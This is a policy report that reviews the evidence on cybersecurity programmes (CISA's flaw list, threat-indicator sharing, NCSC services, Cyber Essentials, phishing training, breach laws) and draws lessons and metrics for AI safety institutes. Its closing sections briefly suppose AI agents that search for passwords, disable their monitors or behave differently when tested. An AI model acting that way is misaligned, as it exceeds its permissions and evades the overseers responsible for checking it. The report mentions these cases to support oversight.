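Outside government, organisations are fixing a smaller share of listed flaws and taking longer to do it. CyberScoop reports that more than 13,000 organisations studied by the telecoms company Verizon fully fixed only 26 per cent of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predates the surge in AI-assisted discovery of flaws, so that surge does not explain the decline. The organisations had more listed flaws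 to deal with, and while the list may still have helped them choose which to fix, it could not increase the number of engineers available to fix them.

The list is also less useful to organisations that cannot install a patch. A factory, for example, may be unable to stop a production line to update the computer that controls it. In *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!*, Huff, Gandu and Novák (2025) examined every entry up to July 2025 and found that most could affect industrial equipment, but only 13 per cent offered a workaround or another protection from the software's maker. For the rest, engineers who cannot install a patch learn of the danger but get no guidance on how else to protect their equipment.

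In June 2026 CISA replaced the rules behind the list. Agencies must now fix high-risk flaws quickly but can defer the others (CISA, 2026). *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) explains that the new directive sorts flaws by whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is on the list, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and how much damage it could do. Some known flaws in government systems now have no fixed deadline. *After Cheap Discovery* supports this choice, which seems better than setting deadlines that agencies will miss.

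Lawmakers could also copy the directive's rule for when a deadline starts and apply it to AI incidents. An agency's deadline is counted from the day CISA lists the flaw or the day the agency's own scan finds it, whichever comes first. CISA can enforce this because agencies already send their scan results to a central dashboard automatically, and those that can't must file them by hand every two weeks. The AI reporting laws have no such dashboard, so an authority usually has to rely on the developer to report truthfully when it detected an incident.

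### Automated Indicator Sharing

Automated Indicator Sharing has a much weaker record. Since 2016 CISA has used this free service to pass technical signs of an attack, such as a hostile internet address, between government and companies within moments. It did fill a gap. *Implementation of CISA 2015*, by Congress's auditors at GAO, says that organisations outside the federal government had no readily available way to share such information before the 2015 law.

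The best evidence comes from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, who is independent of CISA's management. The inspector general's 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, gives annual figures.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
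| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Two participants account for most of the fall in the last column in 2022 and the recovery two years later. Most of the fall came from the departure of a federal participant that had shared about 9 million indicators a year. Most of the recovery came from a cybersecurity company that joined in March 2024 and added more than 4 million indicators to each of two collections. All other participants together shared at most about 2.3 million that year.

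The programme costs about $1 million a month. If it cost that much in both years, the cost per indicator fell from about $11 in 2023 to a little over $1 in 2024. There is no evidence that the extra indicators stopped any attacks, but a manager could still present the lower cost as a tenfold gain in efficiency.

Quality was a problem even when participation was near its peak. DHS OIG (2020) found limited progress in improving it and blamed the small number of contributing participants, delays in receiving technical standards, and a staff shortage. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* reports that a later inspector general audit, covering 2019 and 2020, found the information "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats". OODA Loop's *CISA's Sunset* describes a common complaint that the indicators came without enough context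 to act on. A hospital that receives only an internet address can't tell who is using it, what they want or whether blocking it will cut off a supplier.

CISA did little to win participants back. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* describes a 2024 audit that attributed much of the decline in participation to poor outreach. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* also reports missing information about the programme's funding. A year later, CISA was still working on a strategy for recruiting and keeping participants.

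The audits can also rely on weak evidence. For the 2025 report, the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views and heard from ten, none of them federal. Those ten found the service useful, but people who still use it were probably more likely to respond. The other 125 may have been busy, or may have stopped paying attention to the indicators years ago.

### Sector ISACs

Little measured evidence exists about the ISACs through which banks, utilities and other industries exchange warnings, and much of the research is economic theory. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models companies that share what they know and finds that each has a reason to spend less on its own security and rely on the others. Whether the group ends up safer depends on whether something discourages this free-riding. ISACs try to discourage it with fees, membership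 rules and personal relationships, but their members rarely let outsiders measure the results.

The closest thing to a field test is *Helping Hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022), which followed a volunteer group of more than 4,000 people who pooled information about cyber threats that exploited the COVID-19 pandemic. The group's public blocklist mostly repeated existing industry sources, and at most 3.6 per cent of the web domains on it were related to the pandemic. Those few domains were the valuable ones, because existing abuse-detection systems already covered only 25 per cent of them, compared with 58 per cent of the whole list.

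The group had added automatic quality checks that kept out false alarms but also rejected many of its members' own discoveries. An AI exchange could easily make the same mistake by accepting only information that several sources have already confirmed. A pandemic blocklist is very different, though, from an ISAC for banks, whose members know one another and pay to belong.

### The NCSC's Active Cyber Defence

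The NCSC launched Active Cyber Defence in 2016 to deal automatically with common, unsophisticated attacks. The programme removes malicious websites, checks public bodies' email and websites for weaknesses, and stops government computers from connecting to dangerous addresses. Stevens and colleagues, at King's College London, independently evaluated the programme and judged it promising and cost-effective, but they relied on the NCSC's own figures for its effects.

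Some of those figures are impressive. ITPro's *NCSC blocks millions of cyber attacks launched against UK* reported that the average time to remove a site impersonating a government service fell from 42 hours to 10 in the programme's early days. NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence*, its report on 2022, shows that Britain's share of the world's phishing sites, which trick people into giving up passwords, fell from 5.3 per cent in June 2016 to 1.7 per cent in December 2022. *A Decade of Proactive Protection* (2026), by Netcraft, the contractor that removes the sites, counted 1.2 million takedowns in a year, with over half of phishing addresses gone within an hour.

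The NCSC says it cannot directly attribute the fall in Britain's share to its takedowns. The share also measures where criminals host their sites, not whom they target. If a gang moves a fake tax page from a British server to a foreign one, Britain's share falls even though the page can still defraud the same British taxpayers.

The email figures are more convincing because the measure blocks fake messages directly. An organisation can publish a setting called DMARC that tells other mail systems to reject messages falsely claiming to come from it. In one 30-day period, criminals sent 83 million emails pretending to come from ministerial departments, nearly all of which had strict settings, and the settings blocked 99.6 per cent. Health bodies had adopted strict settings much less often, and only 25 per cent of the fake emails in their names were blocked. However, these are the agency's own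 numbers, and criminals could switch to a similar-looking address that the setting doesn't cover.

It is harder to judge the services that organisations choose to join. Of the schools using the NCSC's email-checking service, 41 per cent had strict settings, compared with 9 per cent in a sample of English schools. But a school that signs up probably has somebody on its staff who cares about email security and might have changed the setting anyway. The NCSC's website scanner raised 12,591 urgent findings in 2022, and users resolved about 95 per cent of them. Some of the findings were expiring certificates, which many schools would have renewed without a reminder.

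### Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a British certificate for organisations that put five basic protections in place. The strongest claim for any of these schemes comes from a minister, who said in the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* that certified organisations were 92 per cent less likely to claim on their cyber insurance, and that the government could "now prove" that the scheme improved security. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) gives an earlier figure of 80 per cent, which it traces to the NCSC's 2023 annual review.

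Neither figure proves that certification reduces claims, because organisations that seek a certificate are likely to be more careful than those that don't, and would presumably make fewer claims even without one. Separating the effect of certification from the effect of this extra care would require an insurer to compare similar companies before and after certification, or the government to offer free certificates at random to some of the companies that wanted them.

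The government-commissioned evaluation doesn't settle the question either. For its *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. Among the holders, 82 per cent were confident that the protections worked against common threats. They also thought they would very likely have adopted the protections anyway. Pye Tait Consulting cautions that these organisations may already have been more inclined towards security, or may be overconfident.

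The protections themselves have better support. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 study in which they mitigated 99 per cent of the internet-based vulnerabilities examined, while none were mitigated without them. This is good evidence that the technology works under conditions the researchers chose, but weaker evidence that it works in a real company, where someone has to keep the protections switched on.

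Even a scheme that works may have little national effect if few organisations join. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 organisations held certificates in February 2024, out of more than 5 million that were eligible. Even if certification prevented 92 per cent of claims, more than 99 per cent of eligible organisations would have gained nothing directly from it.

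### Training and awareness campaigns

The evidence on training is better than the evidence on most of these activities because employers can easily train some staff and not others. The results are mostly disappointing. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system to different kinds of training or none, and sent them ten simulated phishing emails over eight months. Trained employees fell for the emails only about 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Most people who clicked on a fake link spent a minute or less on the training page that followed.

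*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) reports on a 15-month test with more than 14,000 employees of a large company. Showing employees a training page after they clicked a phishing link did not make them more careful, and may have made them less so. The company also gave staff a button for reporting suspicious emails. Enough of them kept using it for the company to detect new phishing campaigns quickly, so a few alert employees could protect the rest.

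National awareness campaigns are harder to test because everyone in the country can see them, which leaves no obvious comparison group. Bada, Sasse and Nurse (2015) reviewed such campaigns in *Cyber Security Awareness Campaigns* and concluded that telling people about a danger rarely changes what they do, and that frightening them doesn't help much either. People need advice that is simple enough to follow and some feedback on whether they are following it. The review is more useful for understanding why campaigns fail than for estimating how often they fail.

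An AI institute should therefore be wary of spending much on general warnings that AI agents can misbehave. It would probably do better to give engineers an easy way to report odd behaviour and to persuade developers to ship agents with safe settings on by default.

### Breach-notification laws

Laws that make companies tell customers about stolen data are among the few cybersecurity policies with a natural comparison group. American states adopted them at different times, so researchers can compare states with and without one. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used consumer reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and found that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by about 6 per cent on average. The later study that Wei and Heim cite found a somewhat larger fall.

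These effects are modest, but they come from independent researchers with a reasonable design. The studies' main weakness is that they measure crime by counting complaints. A law that makes people more aware of identity theft may also lead more of them to report it, in which case the true benefit would be larger than the studies suggest. It is also unclear whether the benefit came from companies taking more care or from customers changing their passwords after a warning. Only the benefit from companies taking more care would carry over to AI incidents that customers could have done nothing about.

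### Why the effects are hard to measure

Attackers respond to what defenders do. If an agency tells everyone to repair the most severe flaws first, researchers could replay last year's attacks to calculate how many the rule would have stopped. But criminals who know the rule may switch to the medium-severity flaws that everyone is now leaving open. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) models this choice and examines when it can make the rule that looked better on past data turn out worse than the alternative.

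Estimates of repair time also vary widely between datasets that seem to measure the same thing, so an agency could choose whichever figure suited it. The median time to repair a listed flaw was 174 days in Bitsight's data and 43 days in Verizon's. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* put the median for critical flaws at 1,668 days, whether or not attackers were using them. Bitsight observes organisations from the outside, while Verizon's patching figures draw on more than a billion records from the security company Qualys (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*), presumably from organisations that pay to have their systems scanned.

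Two sources may agree because one copies the other. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) compared CISA's list with the European Union's and found that only 4 of the 1,632 European records came from the EU agency's own feed, while the rest came from CISA. The paper also notes that CISA started its list in 2021, so a flaw from 2015 could not appear on it for at least six years. An analyst who overlooked this would wrongly conclude that attackers used to be much slower to exploit flaws.

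Counts of reports are probably the figures people are most tempted to misuse. Suppose AI agents cause 1,000 reportable incidents in each of two years, but firms report twice as large a share in the second year because of a new safe harbour. The number of reports would double, while an auditor who searched a random sample of firms' logs each year to check the count would find 50 incidents both times.

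| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that firms report | 20% | 40% |
| Reports received | 200 | 400 |
| Incidents the auditor finds | 50 | 50 |
| Of those, already reported | 10 | 20 |
| Estimated total | 200 × 50 ÷ 10 = 1,000 | 400 × 50 ÷ 20 = 1,000 |

Journalists who see only the reports will write that AI incidents have doubled. A minister might respond by tightening the rules that had just started to work, and firms would learn to report less. The count could mislead even if safety improved. If actual incidents fell to 750 in the second year, firms would still send 300 reports, up from 200 in the first.

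The auditor's search corrects this, because the share of its 50 incidents that firms had already reported is an estimate of the share they report overall. The estimate is rough because the sample is small. If the measured share is 40 per cent, the true share could easily be 27 or 53 per cent, so the total in the second year could be anywhere from about 750 to 1,500. The method also assumes that the auditor is no more likely to find a reported incident than an unreported one. If firms and auditors both mostly notice the dramatic incidents, both will miss the less obvious ones, and the estimated total will be too low.

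The NCSC has had a mild version of this problem. The public sent it 7.1 million reports of suspicious emails and websites in 2022, a third more than the year before, but takedowns did not rise with them. Its contractor had already found most of the malicious sites by other means, and the NCSC thinks more people were probably reporting the same attacks. The reports led to the removal of about 72,000 web addresses, roughly one for every hundred reports.

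### What carries over to AI

The clearest lesson for AI safety institutes is that they need to build trust over several years. Automated Indicator Sharing had legal protection, free software and White House backing, but its membership still fell by 65 per cent from its peak. An AI institute should also expect to lose firms if it treats recruitment as finished once they sign. It should avoid relying on one firm for much of its information, although this will be difficult with so few frontier developers.

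The lesson about feedback also applies to AI safety institutes, for the same reason. Companies complained that they could not use the indicators they received, and most eventually did not even answer the inspector general's questions. Similarly, staff in the phishing studies kept using a button that led to visible action but ignored a page with a lecture on it. An institute therefore has good reason to tell firms what came of their reports.

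A single contact point also seems valuable, although nobody has measured its effect separately. Britain merged several bodies to create one, and Stevens and colleagues describe similar moves in Australia, Canada, the Netherlands and Estonia. The number of governments that copied the idea is weak evidence that it works, but a single contact point costs little and makes the confusing first hour of an incident easier for a firm.

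Because there are so few frontier developers, an institute's director can telephone all of them in a morning, which CISA could never do with the owners of millions of vulnerable computers. But the small number also makes it hard to tell whether warnings work. Edwards could compare federal agencies with a million other organisations, and nobody can run a comparison like that on five or six companies. If two of them improve after an institute's warning and three do not, the difference may be chance.

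In cybersecurity, the company that makes a product, the attacker and the victim are usually separate. A software maker can blame criminals for exploiting a flaw in its product, and the victim can often tell the agency what happened. When an AI agent acts on its own, the product itself causes the harm, and its maker may hold the only good record of what happened. The maker's interests therefore conflict with the institute's much more than a hacked company's conflict with the NCSC's, and a reporting system that relies on victims' goodwill will miss more incidents.

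AI flaws can also be harder to repair than software flaws. CISA lists a flaw only if a remedy exists, and for software the remedy is usually a patch that thousands of organisations can install. An AI developer can sometimes act just as fast by adding a filter or blocking a tool. But if a model tends to look for passwords when a task gets difficult, the developer may have to retrain it, which can take months and may introduce new faults. An AI list that copied CISA's rule would therefore leave out some of the most important problems. It should accept problems that have no remedy yet and include steps users can take in the meantime, such as keeping agents away from old logs. Only 13 per cent of CISA's entries include a workaround, which shows how easily an agency can neglect this kind of advice.

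AI safety institutes also have few agreed indicators to exchange. Computers can automatically match a hostile address or the fingerprint of a malicious file, but there is no standard code for a model that "disables its monitor when it runs short of time". For now, people will have to write and read these warnings, which is slower. Still, the experience of Automated Indicator Sharing suggests that 50 well-explained warnings may be more useful than ten million addresses.

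An AI institute can give a model the same task before and after a fix, hundreds of times if necessary. Cybersecurity agencies lack this advantage, since an agency like the NCSC can't have the same criminals attack again after defences change. Repeated testing avoids much of the difficulty of having so few firms. It works only if the model behaves in a test as it does in normal use, and a capable model may be able to tell when it is being tested.

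### Six measures for an AI institute

An institute should not judge itself by the number of tests it runs or reports it receives, because both can rise while safety stays the same. Six other measures would be harder to misread.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | Number of leading models tested before release, out of all those released, and the days available for each | Developers launch before testing ends, or stop submitting models |
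| Confirmed fixes | Share of serious flaws that are gone when the institute tests again after 90 days | The institute knows how many flaws it found but not how many remain |
| Speed | Median days from event to detection, and from detection to report | Reports come sooner but detection takes as long as before |
| Coverage | Share of incidents found in independent log searches that firms had already reported | Victims or journalists keep finding serious incidents first |
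| Use of warnings | Share of recipients who reply, and share who changed something | Few reply, or a firm suffers a failure it had been warned about |
| Accuracy | Serious problems discovered after release that the institute's tests had caught, out of all those discovered | Outsiders repeatedly find within weeks what the tests missed |

Rough baselines already exist for some of these measures. For speed, the baseline is the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which took 72 days to detect and nine days to report. For the use of warnings, it is the ten replies the inspector general received from 135 participants, or 7 per cent, a low standard that any institute ought to beat.

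The measures can conflict. An institute that insists on more time with each model may find that developers submit fewer models. Better coverage will also make the other figures look worse for a while, because log searches will uncover old, undetected incidents, which lengthen the median delay. An institute should therefore publish all six measures together and explain sudden changes. With perhaps 20 important models a year, it should give counts as well as percentages, since a single model would change a percentage by five points.

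An institute could also raise its share of confirmed fixes by reporting many trivial flaws that developers can repair quickly. To prevent this, it could agree on a severity scale with outside experts before testing starts and count only flaws above a certain level. The retest should also try variations on the original attack, because a developer may have blocked one wording without fixing the underlying weakness.

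Somebody outside the institute should check the figures. The decline of Automated Indicator Sharing is well documented because the 2015 law required inspectors general to report on information sharing every two years. H.R. 9363 would instead have the commerce secretary report on the US center, so the department would be assessing its own work. Britain could give the job to the National Audit Office, which already examines government programmes for Parliament.

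Audits need some consequence, however. In 2020 the inspector general told CISA to get more participants to contribute and to hire staff for outreach, and CISA agreed. Four years later the number of participants had fallen by almost two-thirds. A legislature could require the institute to answer each audit in public within three months. If a recommendation were still open a year later, the director could be required to explain why to the committee that approves the institute's budget.
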